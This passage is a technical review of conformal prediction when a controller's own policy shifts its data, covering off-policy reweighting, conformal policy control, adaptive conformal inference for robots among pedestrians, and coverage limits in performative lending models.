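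If a planner is deterministic, its old and new policies usually don't overlap. If the new policy brakes slightly harder in the first step, every recorded run has probability zero under it. All the planners in the earlier driving studies are deterministic, so reweighting would require adding noise to them first. Gaussian noise is unbounded and can push the car into the tube. Bounded noise avoids this, but the new policy may then use only controls within the old policy's range.

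The controller can instead randomise once per encounter, between complete plans, which keeps more of the data usable because the ratio then has a single factor. In the yielding example, the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.56, so the effective sample size is 64% of the actual one, however long the encounter lasts. The drawback is that the new policy can only change how often it uses the existing plans.

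### Particles and racing cars

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) applies the trajectory ratio to several interacting agents, one or more of which change policy. "Off-policy" means predicting the results of one policy from data collected under another. The method includes the changing agent's actions in the predicted trajectory. Without them, it would have to average over every action that could have led to the observed positions, which requires knowing the dynamics.

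In the crossing example, the car can compute the new case's weight once it has its own location. But a trajectory's weight depends on actions the car hasn't taken yet, so every possible outcome has its own weight and threshold. Checking them all is infeasible in a space of up to 72 dimensions. Kuipers and colleagues instead use the largest weight of any trajectory in the region, which can only enlarge the region.

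They find this largest weight by simulating trajectories with a learned model of the dynamics and the other agents. The search therefore depends on how the other agents are modelled, even though their behaviour cancelled in the ratio. If the search misses the largest weight, the region is too small.

A designer could avoid the search by limiting the policy. If no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1.1, the weight of a 50-step trajectory is at most 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. With α = 0.05, the radius is then finite once there are roughly 2,200 runs.

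The first test used three simulated particles that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The old policy took a random action 10% of the time. The new policy also moved down, regardless of the situation, with a probability between 10% and 30%. With a coverage target of 95%, ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage even at the smallest shift, and it lost up to 20% across all the tests. The reweighted regions kept their coverage until the downward bias exceeded 20%, then fell below the target because the search underestimated the largest weight.

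If the two policies are otherwise alike and the particle would normally not move down, the squared likelihood ratio averages about 1.4 per step at the smallest bias and 4.5 at the largest. Over the 12 predicted steps, the formula then divides the effective sample size by about 50 at the smallest bias and about 70 million at the largest. Nearly all regions should therefore be infinite at the largest bias, but only 5% were, and the share stopped growing at a bias of 20%. Both results are consistent with a search that misses the largest weights.

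In the second test, a racing car competed against two others, and the new policy took random actions more often than the old one. At the largest shift, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 93.0% coverage and the reweighted version 95.5%. Calibrating on data from the new policy gave 94.2%, so reweighting had little coverage to recover. The predictions spanned only four time steps, and the search used the true simulator instead of a learned model. Kuipers and colleagues say that larger shifts can make the guarantee trivial, and they leave those results out.

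### When the weights are estimated

If the engineers don't know the old policy's probabilities, they have to estimate the weights. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, prove what this costs for decisions with a single step. If ŵ is the estimate and w the true weight, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ · (average of |ŵ − w| under the old policy).

This is the total-variation bound again. Weighting by ŵ gives correct coverage for the distribution that ŵ describes. When ŵ averages 1, the subtracted term is the total variation distance between that distribution and the true one.

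In a toy experiment with a 90% coverage target, the largest policy change reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 85%. Reweighting with estimated weights raised it to 91%, and with true weights to 90%. A competing importance-sampling method reached 94%, but its intervals were more than four times as long.

Errors in the estimated ratios compound over a trajectory. If each ratio is within 0.2% of the true one, the weight can be off by about 10% after 50 steps, and the guarantee loses at most about 5 percentage points. If each ratio is off by up to 2%, the guarantee can lose 85 points, which makes it worthless.

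Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the weights without knowing any probabilities. They train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, and its odds are proportional to the likelihood ratio. On the wing data, this gave 91.0% coverage. But the classifier needs inputs from the new distribution, and a car can only collect those by driving under the new policy. A controller that logs its own probabilities doesn't need those inputs to compute the weights.

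### When the old data choose the new policy

The weighted quantile assumes that the new distribution was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration data. In a closed loop it usually wasn't, because the planner uses a radius computed from those data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. In their main example, a protein engineer trains a model on measured proteins, uses it to design a new one, and wants an error margin for the design. They also list self-driving software as an example. Their definition requires the distribution of outcomes for a given input to stay the same, so a pedestrian who reacts to the car fits the definition only if the input includes the car's actions.

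Their repair weights case i by its density under the distribution the designer would have chosen if the new case had been in the data set and case i had been the new one. With these weights, the usual coverage guarantee holds for any design procedure that ignores the order of the data, even an erratic one. In general, computing the weights means retraining the model for every data point and every candidate outcome, though a shortcut makes this practical for some simple models. The prediction regions also grow as the designs move away from the old data.

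Splitting the data avoids this work. The engineers use one half to choose the new policy and the other to calibrate. The new policy is fixed given the first half, so ordinary weights are enough.

A loop that runs for many rounds is harder to handle, because each round's data depend on the data from all earlier rounds. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument about the unlabelled cases to any joint distribution that has a density. The weight of case i is the total probability of all orderings of the data in which i comes last, divided by the total over all orderings. For independent data, this gives the ordinary likelihood weights.

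The exact weights are impractical to compute because there are too many orderings. Even when most terms cancel, 32 initial calibration cases followed by ten rounds of one case each require about 5 × 10¹⁵ terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore account only for the last few rounds. Using only the last three leaves about 69,000 terms, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

They tested the approximation on simulated protein design and on active learning, in which a model chooses which data to collect next. Accounting for three or four rounds kept coverage at the target over ten rounds of protein design with a neural network, and accounting for three kept it there over 70 rounds of active learning. Ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round correction had coverage below the target. The corrected intervals were occasionally infinite. To avoid this, they propose limiting how far each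 round may move from the data.

### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

All these methods describe the errors of a policy that has already been chosen. Using them to pick the least conservative of many candidates would favour policies that look safe by chance. *Conformal Policy Control*, published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, makes the choice of policy part of the calibration.

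The method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most α, and an optimised policy π₁ that nobody has tested. The loss can be any number between 0 and a known bound B. For a car, it could be 1 if the car comes too close to a pedestrian and 0 otherwise. The deployed policy lies between the two:

π^(β)(a) is proportional to the smaller of π₁(a) and β · π₀(a).

A small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the optimised one. Suppose a car's safe policy waits at the kerb 90% of the time and goes 10%, while the optimised policy waits 20% and goes 80%. With β = 1.8, the smaller of β times the safe probability and the optimised probability is 0.2 for waiting and 0.18 for going. After these values are rescaled to sum to 1, the car goes 47% of the time. If waiting leads to a violation 1% of the time and going 20%, the overall violation rate is 10%, so 1.8 is the largest acceptable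 β with unlimited data and α = 0.1.

With real data, the algorithm tries increasing values of β. For each one, it reweights the recorded losses to match π^(β), assumes the next case has the worst possible loss, B, and checks whether the weighted average is at most α. It stops at the first β that fails and uses the previous one. It starts from the safe end because the loss need not rise steadily with β, and a policy with a large β may look safe by chance.

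The guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures stability, meaning the average relative change in the chosen β when one swaps a calibration case for the new one. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem takes ε as given, so a designer who wants a number has to find it separately.

The proof also needs the policy to change smoothly with β. The formula for π^(β) ensures this, since raising β by 10% changes no action's probability by more than 10%. This is the only smoothness condition, and it concerns the controller's own policy. The margins for policy changes depended instead on κ, which includes the pedestrians' reactions and which nobody could measure safely.

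The safety claim bounds the rate of violations directly, without the tube that the composite claim uses. But the bound holds only on average over calibration sets and situations, and it assumes that the mix of situations doesn't change. A car's action affects the next situation it faces, so an engineer would have to treat a whole encounter as one decision, with the complete plan as the action.

The experiments come from machine learning and biology. In one, the method filters false claims out of a language model's answers to medical questions, but the policy and data are fixed, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when actions shift the data. In the second, a model repeatedly chooses new training data from three tabular data sets while avoiding an artificial forbidden region. With α = 0.2, the method kept violations at the permitted level while the model's error fell. In some cases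 the final error was lower than without the restriction.

In the third and most demanding experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a function that imitates the design of biological molecules scored them. Some sequences were infeasible, just as some proteins can't be produced. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With control, it stayed near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

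These results show that the method can hold a violation rate at a chosen level through several rounds of feedback. They give less evidence that it can hold a rate that would be tolerable on a road. The theorem also requires exact weights, but the experiments replaced the earlier policies with a single mixture and estimated the new case's largest weight from samples, which can miss it.

### A guarantee for the data in hand

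A guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets is weak for an operator who has just one. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for the stronger guarantee that, in each round, the chosen policy's expected loss exceeds α with probability at most δ.

The method estimates each candidate's loss and adds a margin for the largest underestimate among the candidates. Because the margin covers all of them at once, the designer may choose any that passes. If none passes, the controller returns to a policy already known to be safe.

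The algorithm finds the margin with a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap. It multiplies each data point's contribution to the estimation error by an independent standard normal random number, sums the results for each candidate, and records the largest sum. It repeats this many times and sets the margin to the (1 − δ)-quantile of the recorded values. The bootstrap matches the distribution of the true error only in the limit of many rounds, so the guarantee is asymptotic and may not hold after only ten or twenty rounds.

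It also requires a fixed, finite set of candidates, action probabilities that stay above some positive minimum, situations drawn independently from one distribution, and data-collecting policies that stabilize over time. A loop that oscillates may not meet the last condition.

To compute the weights, Guo and colleagues replace the sum over orderings with a table of how likely each past policy was to take each recorded action. Sinkhorn's algorithm rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1, and the last row gives the weights. They report a small approximation error in their tests.

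The error can be larger when one case dominates. Suppose a single old policy produced 101 cases, of which 100 have a likelihood ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 100. The exact weight of the unusual case is 50%, but the rescaled table gives it about 38%. If that case was a collision, the estimate understates the risk. Cases with such high ratios are more likely when the policy changes a lot.

The main comparison covered three tasks. The policy had to keep missed diagnoses below 4% in a breast cancer task, choose the worst investment at most 10% of the time in a stock-picking task, and keep wrong answers to at most 10% of those it gave in a question-answering task. The methods compared included *Conformal Policy Control*, a version with ordinary likelihood weights, and one that adjusts its threshold online. Over 200 to 500 repetitions, the high-probability version had the lowest loss in each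 task and met its target, a δ of 0.1 in the first two tasks and 0.2 in the third. A fourth test, again with fixed data and no policy updates, filtered false claims out of medical answers, and the share of false claims stayed within every limit tried.

The method has the lowest loss partly because it is more cautious than the baselines, which aim for a weaker guarantee. The question-answering task used a fixed sequence of models, so only the breast cancer and stock-picking tasks involve feedback. The breast cancer task began with 50 cases, shared between training and calibration, which is far from the limit in which the theorem applies. The method's good results on that task are therefore evidence that it works in practice, but not evidence for the theorem.

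An engineer can get a finite-sample guarantee in a simpler setting, where all the runs come independently from one old policy, the new policy is fixed in advance, and no trajectory's weight exceeds 2. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 99% confidence, the true violation rate is then at most about 3 percentage points above the weighted rate in 10,000 runs. A policy with a weighted rate of 6.9% therefore passes a limit of 10%. With 1,000 runs, the margin grows to 9.6 points, and a policy passes only if its weighted rate is at most 0.4%.

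Over 50 random steps, a maximum weight of 2 lets each action's probability rise by only about 1.4%. A car that instead randomises once per encounter, when it picks a plan, can double that plan's frequency under the same limit. Raising a plan from 1% of encounters to 64% would still take six rounds of doubling, with new data collected after each.

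## A robot that adjusts its prediction regions while it moves

A robot moving among people learns at every time step whether its last prediction region was wide enough. It can widen the next region after a miss and narrow it after a hit, without a model of how its actions affect the people. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, made this a simple rule and proved a bound on its misses that holds for any data.

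### A bound that needs no probabilities

Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed miscoverage level α with a working level αₜ. At step t, the radius is the (1−αₜ)-quantile of past scores. Let errₜ be 1 if the true position falls outside the region and 0 otherwise. The next level is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is now a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss.

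When the level is below 0, the region is infinite and can't miss, so the level can only rise. When the level is above 1, the region is empty and always misses, so the level can only fall. No update moves the level by more than γ, so a level that starts between 0 and 1 stays between −γ and 1+γ.

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses),

and therefore

(number of misses)/T − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

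The right side is at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT) and at least −(1 − α₁ + γ)/(γT). So the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(γT).

The proof doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them or pedestrians swerve because the robot did. The only fact it uses in place of exchangeability is that an infinite prediction region always contains the true outcome and an empty one never does.

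That requirement is very weak, so the guarantee is too. In the invented loop T(r) = 1 + 1.2r, no finite radius is valid, so every finite region misses more than 10% of the time. The rule still achieves a 10% average by mixing these regions with infinite ones, which a planner cannot route around.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock volatility, which the forecaster presumably doesn't influence. Its coverage over two-year windows stayed close to the 90% target, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed.

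### Fifty steps and a crossing

For a robot with γ = 0.05, α₁ = 0.1 and an episode of 50 steps, the bound on the gap between the miss rate and the 10% target is 0.38, which permits any miss rate from 0 to 48%. But 0.38 comes from the harmless case where the regions are too wide. The proof also shows that the miss rate can exceed 10% by at most 0.15/2.5 = 0.06, which allows eight misses in the episode. With γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès used, the limit is 26 misses. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the regions fluctuate more.

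The bound also doesn't restrict when the misses happen. Suppose the set of past scores stays fixed, and the robot spends 45 steps on an empty path and then five at a crossing where it meets people. On the path its regions never miss, so the level climbs from 0.1 to 0.325, and the radius shrinks from the 90% quantile of the past scores to the 67.5% quantile. At the crossing all five regions miss, which brings the level back to 0.1. The miss rate over the episode is the promised 10%. But in this example the rule makes the crossing more dangerous, because it shrinks the regions on the empty path, just before the robot meets people.

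A rule can achieve good average coverage without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that uses the largest possible radius for the first 90% of T steps and a radius of zero for the rest. If the zero radius always misses, the rule's miss rate exceeds 10% by at most 1/T, a tighter bound than the adaptive rule's.

A partial fix is to require the right average miss rate within each group of steps, such as those at crossings. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this group-conditional coverage. The simplest version keeps a separate working level for crossings, so quiet stretches no longer affect it. The number of misses at crossings is then at most three more than 10% of the crossing steps. This limit is useful after 1,000 such steps, but it still allows three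 misses in the first five. The robot must also recognise a crossing before it makes the prediction.

### A drone and a frisbee

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) is an early attempt to plan with these regions. It allows the distribution of the other agents' paths to depend on the robot's trajectory, which the earlier planner by Lindemann and colleagues did not allow. The controller needs no calibration runs because it collects its scores during the current run.

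It plans several steps ahead but can't yet check the predictions it has just made. So for three-step-ahead predictions, for instance, it scores the one from three steps ago. As with Binny and Dixit's vehicles, the guarantee concerns only the one-step errors. If the planner always finds a plan, the probability of satisfying the safety constraint, averaged over T steps, is at least

1 − α − (α₁ + γ)/(γT).

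This is the composite claim in averaged form.

Since no planner can avoid an infinite region, Dixit and colleagues cap the radius at the largest error that the obstacle's physical limits allow. The proof still holds if the cap is a true bound. They also keep the working level between 0 and 1. This is harmless if the level is clipped only to look up the radius, but feeding the clipped value back into the update erases the record of earlier misses. With γ = 0.05, a level reset to 0 rises to 0.005 one step later. If there are 1,000 past scores, the region is then finite again and can miss, so in the worst case half of all steps are misses.

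The controller was tested on a simulated drone that dodges a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 simulations at each of two failure levels. The controller ran ten step sizes in parallel and weighted them by past performance, using the last 30 measurements.

At a failure level of 2.5%, the optimisation was feasible in 83.8% of cases, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. At 5%, the figures were 80.9% and 100%. When a bootstrap or a Kalman filter estimated the uncertainty instead, more cases were feasible (87.4% to 97.6%), and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of them. Both methods also kept the drone much further from the frisbee. At the 2.5% level, the drone's average closest distance to the frisbee with the adaptive regions was about a fifth of the distance with the bootstrap and just over half of that with the Kalman filter.

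The adaptive regions made the drone less cautious, but the planning problem had no feasible solution in more than 16% of cases, and the safety theorem assumes that it always has one. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to sudden changes in region size when the step size is too large. The small number of ranked measurements may also contribute, because at both failure levels the radius is close to the largest recent error and can jump when that error enters or leaves the window. The frisbee doesn't react to the drone either, so the experiment tests adaptation to a poor predictor but not to a shift caused by the controller's own actions.

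### A safety margin that depends on the scene

In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee for each time step instead of an average. Their robot uses a barrier function, h = distance² − 1, which is nonnegative when the robot is at least 1 metre from a person. The barrier condition depends on what the person does next, which the robot must predict. Let b be the true value of the condition's left side and b̂ its predicted value. The robot chooses a control with b̂ ≥ m, where the margin m covers the prediction error.

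The margin comes from conformal risk control, which limits an expected loss instead of a miss probability. The loss is the amount by which the error exceeds the margin, max(0, |b − b̂| − m). Gonzales and colleagues simulate many encounters under a baseline controller and find the smallest margins that keep a weighted average of this loss, plus a correction for the sample size, below α. They then train a small recurrent network to predict these margins from the positions of the robot and the person, their distance, b̂ and the time. During an encounter, the network updates the margin at every step from these inputs, whereas adaptive conformal inference adjusts its regions based on past misses.

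The theorem starts from an expected loss of at most α + β, where β measures how far the data are from exchangeable. If ε = (α + β)/p, then by Markov's inequality the error exceeds m + ε with probability at most p. A robot that is safe now and uses the margin m + ε therefore stays safe through the next step with probability at least 1 − p. The proof also assumes a finite bound on the prediction error.

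With α = 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires an extra margin of ε = 1 + 100β. Even if β is zero and the predictions are perfect, this margin keeps the robot about 1.41 metres away in the long run instead of 1. If β is 0.05, the distance is 2.65 metres. The algorithm's filter uses m without ε, so the theorem doesn't give the intended 99% guarantee.

β is unknown, though Gonzales and colleagues expect it to be small when the data change gradually. But the margins come from runs of the baseline controller, and adding them changes the controller, which causes a policy-induced shift. The guarantee includes the unknown effect of this shift. Even a true 99% guarantee at each step would ensure very little over an encounter of 80 steps, because the failure probabilities could add up to 80%.

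They ran 100 simulations of head-on encounters and 500 of crowds, with pedestrians generated by a diffusion model trained on real trajectories. The table shows the percentages they report.

| Scenario | Method | Collisions | Constraint violations | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | No margin | 16.0 | 57.0 | 100.0 |
| | Fixed margin | 0.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| | Varying margin | 2.0 | 15.0 | 78.0 |
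| Crowd | No margin | 38.8 | 81.4 | 96.4 |
| | Fixed margin | 10.2 | 49.0 | 31.6 |
| | Varying margin | 3.0 | 53.2 | 84.8 |
| | Sampling-based planner | 34.4 | 81.2 | 77.6 |

The varying margin gives the best compromise. In the crowd it led to fewer collisions than the fixed margin, perhaps because the fixed margin left the robot hardly able to move out of the way. But the pedestrian model learned from scenes without robots, so the results are weak evidence of how people would react to one. Gonzales and colleagues say that a distribution shift would hurt the method, and that errors in the learned margins rule out a full guarantee in practice.

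### Adjusting the decision itself

A region can miss in ways that don't matter, for example when a pedestrian far behind the robot turns around. Adaptive conformal inference would still widen the regions. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, leave out the regions and adjust the decisions directly. A number λ sets how aggressive the decision is. After each step the robot observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates

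λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is now the permitted average loss and η the step size. A large loss makes the next decision more cautious.

The proof adds up the updates as before, but it needs a replacement for the infinite region that never misses. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the controller is "eventually safe": there is a setting λ_safe such that K consecutive steps at or below it keep the average loss within ε, whatever the other agents do. If λ doesn't start more than one update below λ_safe, the average loss over T ≥ K steps is at most

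ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/T.

With λ_safe = 0, K = 1 and η = γ, this is the bound on excess misses from adaptive conformal inference.

The assumption that a λ_safe exists always holds for prediction regions, because the whole space is an allowed region. Whether it holds for a robot depends on the robot's surroundings. If people can walk into a stationary robot, stopping may not be safe, and then no λ_safe exists.

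The main experiment replays one crowded scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of aerial recordings of pedestrians. λ weights the robot's distance from people against its progress, and the target is an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. At the three larger step sizes, the robot crossed the scene in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At the smallest step size, it collided even though its average distance of 3.3 metres met the target.

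Planners that used adaptive conformal inference took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every step size tried, despite average distances above 4.5 metres. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute the collisions to regions that sometimes adapted too slowly and at other times grew so large that the robot had to stand still and people walked into it. The second problem arose partly because the pedestrians were replayed from recordings and couldn't step around the robot. One scene is also too little evidence to show which method is safer.

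*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) combines this update with barrier functions and again bounds the average loss. Gonzales and colleagues object to average bounds, arguing that control around people needs a guarantee at each time step.

### From an average to an episode

For one episode, the composite claim requires a high probability that the tube contains the person's whole path. The adaptive rule can't guarantee this. It limits the number of misses in T steps to αT + α₁/γ + 1, which is at least 1 for any α and γ. This limit therefore never rules out a miss in the next episode, and it gives no useful bound on the probability of one.

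Later planners have the same gap. The per-step theorem in *CoSMO* (2026), a method for robots that map their surroundings, assumes coverage at that step, and its corollary for the online method concerns long-run average safety. *CoCoNav* (2026), which steers robots through crowds, also gives a long-run bound on misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider such a bound generally the best possible without assumptions about the data.

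A designer can apply the rule to whole episodes by scoring each episode by its largest error and updating once when it ends. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, at most 103 of 1,000 episodes contain a miss, however people react, provided the robot stays put whenever the region is infinite. The tube of an episode picked at random from those 1,000 afterwards therefore has at most a 10.3% chance of having failed. The same limit may not hold for the next episode, which is the only one the pedestrian in front of the car faces, because its tube may be unusually narrow after a run of easy episodes. The margin of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues does protect the next episode, but it requires a bound on how strongly people react.

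*When World Models Lie* (2026) comes closer to a guarantee for a single trajectory by capping the adaptive radius at a value calibrated on whole trajectories. With high probability, the share of missed steps in a new trajectory stays below a stated limit. This again requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the calibration data. The limit also includes a term for the time the rule needs to adapt. With a step size of 0.05, a target of 10% and 50 steps, that term alone is 0.38.

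A limit on the average loss is enough when losses add up and no single one is a disaster. In another simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt and is allowed to fail on up to 5% of its attempts. The controller sets the belt's speed, and a faster belt causes more failures, so the controller shifts its own data at every step. Over 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each, the rule kept the average failure rate within the limit, and it did not need a model of how speed affected failures. A factory can budget for dropped items, whichever ones they are. A limit on the average is also enough for their simulated trader, who must keep losses below 25% a year.

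Engineers can also use the rule to find a radius before anyone relies on it. They simulate one encounter at a time, raising the radius after each miss and lowering it slightly after each hit. If the loop map has a slope below 1, the radius tends to move toward the fixed point, because misses are too frequent below that point and too rare above it. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that long-run coverage also holds when the updates get smaller over time, as long as they don't shrink too fast. Smaller updates should let the radius settle, and the engineers can then put that radius through the freeze-and-check procedure.

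## Lending rules that change borrowers: the limits of calibration at equilibrium

A bank that retrains its credit model on its own borrowers is in a loop much like the planner's. If the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The next model then learns from defaults that the previous one helped cause. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

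Let D(f) be the distribution of the data when the bank uses predictor f. A predictor f is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower expected loss on D(f). Retraining on data from D(f) then returns f, just as recalibrating at the fixed point returns the same radius.

A stable predictor isn't necessarily the best one. In one example, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. The forecast with the lowest loss is more extreme than the stable one, because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

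Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable predictor if

ρ = Lβ/γ < 1.

Here L bounds how far the data distribution moves, in 1-Wasserstein distance, per unit change in the predictor's parameters, β bounds how quickly the gradient of the loss changes, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the population reacts abruptly, there may be no stable predictor. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

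Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that just above ρ = 1, finding a stable predictor can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by letting the bank pick at random among several models, because a suitable mixture is stable however the population reacts. Both papers are about finding an equilibrium, whereas Mahrous and Di Pietro study what coverage a prediction set can have at one. Their paper is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs.

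### A cut-off and the applicants near it

Suppose the bank lends to everyone whose credit score X, between 0 and 1, is at least θ. Let Y = 1 mean default. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's example, a loan changes the probability of default by λ:

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = g₀(x) + λ if x ≥ θ, and g₀(x) otherwise.

The effect can have either sign, since a loan gives the borrower cash but also debt. Take λ as positive. If the bank moves the cut-off from θ to θ′, only applicants with scores between the two are affected, and each one's probability of default changes by λ. Let B be the maximum density of the scores. Then

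TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ λ · P(X lies between θ and θ′) ≤ λB|θ − θ′|.

The sensitivity is therefore L = λB. Mahrous and Di Pietro define L using total variation distance instead of Wasserstein distance because total variation directly bounds the change in coverage.

For instance, suppose a loan raises the probability of default by 10 percentage points. If scores are spread evenly, B = 1 and L = 0.1. If half of all applicants are spread evenly over a band 0.04 wide and the density is lower elsewhere, B = 12.5 and L = 1.25. A small change in the cut-off within that band affects many people.

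### Coverage near the equilibrium

Let f* be a stable predictor and f̂ the predictor the bank has reached by retraining, within ε of f*. The bank fixes f̂ and calibrates on fresh data from D(f̂). By the transfer theorem, the resulting prediction sets have coverage at least 1 − α − Lε under D(f*).

The proof has two steps. First, f̂ was fixed before the calibration data came in, so the rank argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α under D(f̂). Second, moving from D(f̂) to D(f*) changes coverage by at most the total variation distance between them, which is at most Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, a 90% guarantee falls to 88%. The theorem lists L < 1 as an assumption, but neither step uses it.

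The guarantee covers an unusual situation, in which the bank applies prediction sets made for f̂ to the population that f* produces. While the bank uses f̂, its borrowers come from D(f̂) and the first step alone gives the full 90%. The second step matters if the bank later moves to f* but keeps the old prediction sets. If it recalibrated after the move, the first step would apply again.

### Two environments that look the same

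For L ≥ 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no procedure with a finite amount of data can guarantee coverage at equilibrium in every environment and still rule out at least one outcome. The proof uses a population of identical applicants. The predictor is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the predicted probability of default, and the loss is the squared error. In the two environments, the true probabilities of default are

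p₊(θ) = min(θ + e, 1 − e) and p₋(θ) = max(θ − e, e),

where e is tiny. In the first environment, borrowers default slightly more often than predicted, and in the second, slightly less often. Both functions have a slope of at most 1, so L = 1.

Under squared loss, retraining sets θ to the observed default rate. The only stable prediction is 1 − e in the first environment and e in the second, so at equilibrium almost everyone defaults in the first and almost nobody does in the second. A prediction set containing only "default" is valid at the first equilibrium, and one containing only "no default" is valid at the second. The set containing both outcomes is valid at either equilibrium but gives no information about whether a borrower will default.

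To choose the right single outcome, the bank must know which environment it is in. But for any θ, the two default probabilities differ by at most 2e. With n borrowers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two possible data records is at most 4ne/(1−e), however the bank chooses its predictions. For 1,000 borrowers and e = 0.0001, this is about 0.4, so any rule for guessing the environment must be wrong at least 27% of the time in one of the two environments. More data doesn't remove the problem, because for every n, the bank can't reliably tell the environments apart if e is small enough.

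The proof covers L > 1 because the same two environments also satisfy every looser limit on L. It shows that the class of environments with L ≥ 1 contains a hard pair, but not that every environment in the class is hard. Mahrous and Di Pietro claim more than the proof shows when they call useful prediction sets impossible in this regime. The theorem doesn't rule them out for the bank with L = 1.25, which may know a lot about its borrowers.

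If coverage only has to hold on average over data sets, a procedure can also achieve at least 90% coverage in any environment by returning both outcomes 90% of the time and guessing a single one otherwise. The theorem has to exclude such procedures by requiring an informative answer much more often than 10% of the time.

### A bank that stops retraining

In both environments, a bank can get an informative and valid prediction set if it does not require an equilibrium. If it fixes θ = 1 − e, the default probability is 1 − e in the first environment and 1 − 2e in the second. In either case, a set containing only "default" covers nearly everyone, and the bank can confirm this by calibrating on its own borrowers. This is the first step of the transfer theorem, and it works for any L, as the frozen-policy check does for a planner.

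In the second environment, θ = 1 − e isn't stable, but it differs from the default rate it produces by only e. Each round of retraining with unlimited data would lower θ by e. With e = 0.0001, reaching the equilibrium at the other end would take about 10,000 rounds. The bank has only 1,000 borrowers in the impossibility proof, so it may never encounter the population whose coverage the proof is about.

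The bank could also fix θ = e and get a population in which almost nobody defaults. The two choices are about equally accurate, but borrowers would prefer the second. The bank cannot use coverage to decide which one it should choose.

If the bank fixes its predictor, it has to calibrate again when the bank or its borrowers change, just as it would with a frozen policy. The bank can also calibrate Farina and Perdomo's mixtures, with the same limitation, by fixing the probability of picking each model and collecting data while it picks at random.

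### The price of feedback

Below L = 1, coverage at equilibrium is possible but takes more data as L grows. Mahrous and Di Pietro again compare two environments, now with default probabilities a + Lθ and a + δ + Lθ. Setting each equal to θ gives the equilibria

θ₀* = a/(1−L) and θ₁* = (a+δ)/(1−L).

A difference of δ in the borrowers' behaviour becomes δ/(1−L) at equilibrium. If δ is 0.01, the equilibria differ by 0.02 at L = 0.5 and by 0.10 at L = 0.9.

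With n borrowers, the bank can't reliably detect a δ much below 1/√n. Its coverage at equilibrium can therefore fall short by an amount of order

1 / ((1−L)√n).

Keeping this shortfall fixed requires n to grow like 1/(1−L)², which Mahrous and Di Pietro call the "price of performativity". Compared with a population that doesn't react, the bank needs about 4 times as much data at L = 0.5, 11 times at L = 0.7 and 100 times at L = 0.9. The bank that fixes its predictor and calibrates on its own borrowers doesn't need this extra data.

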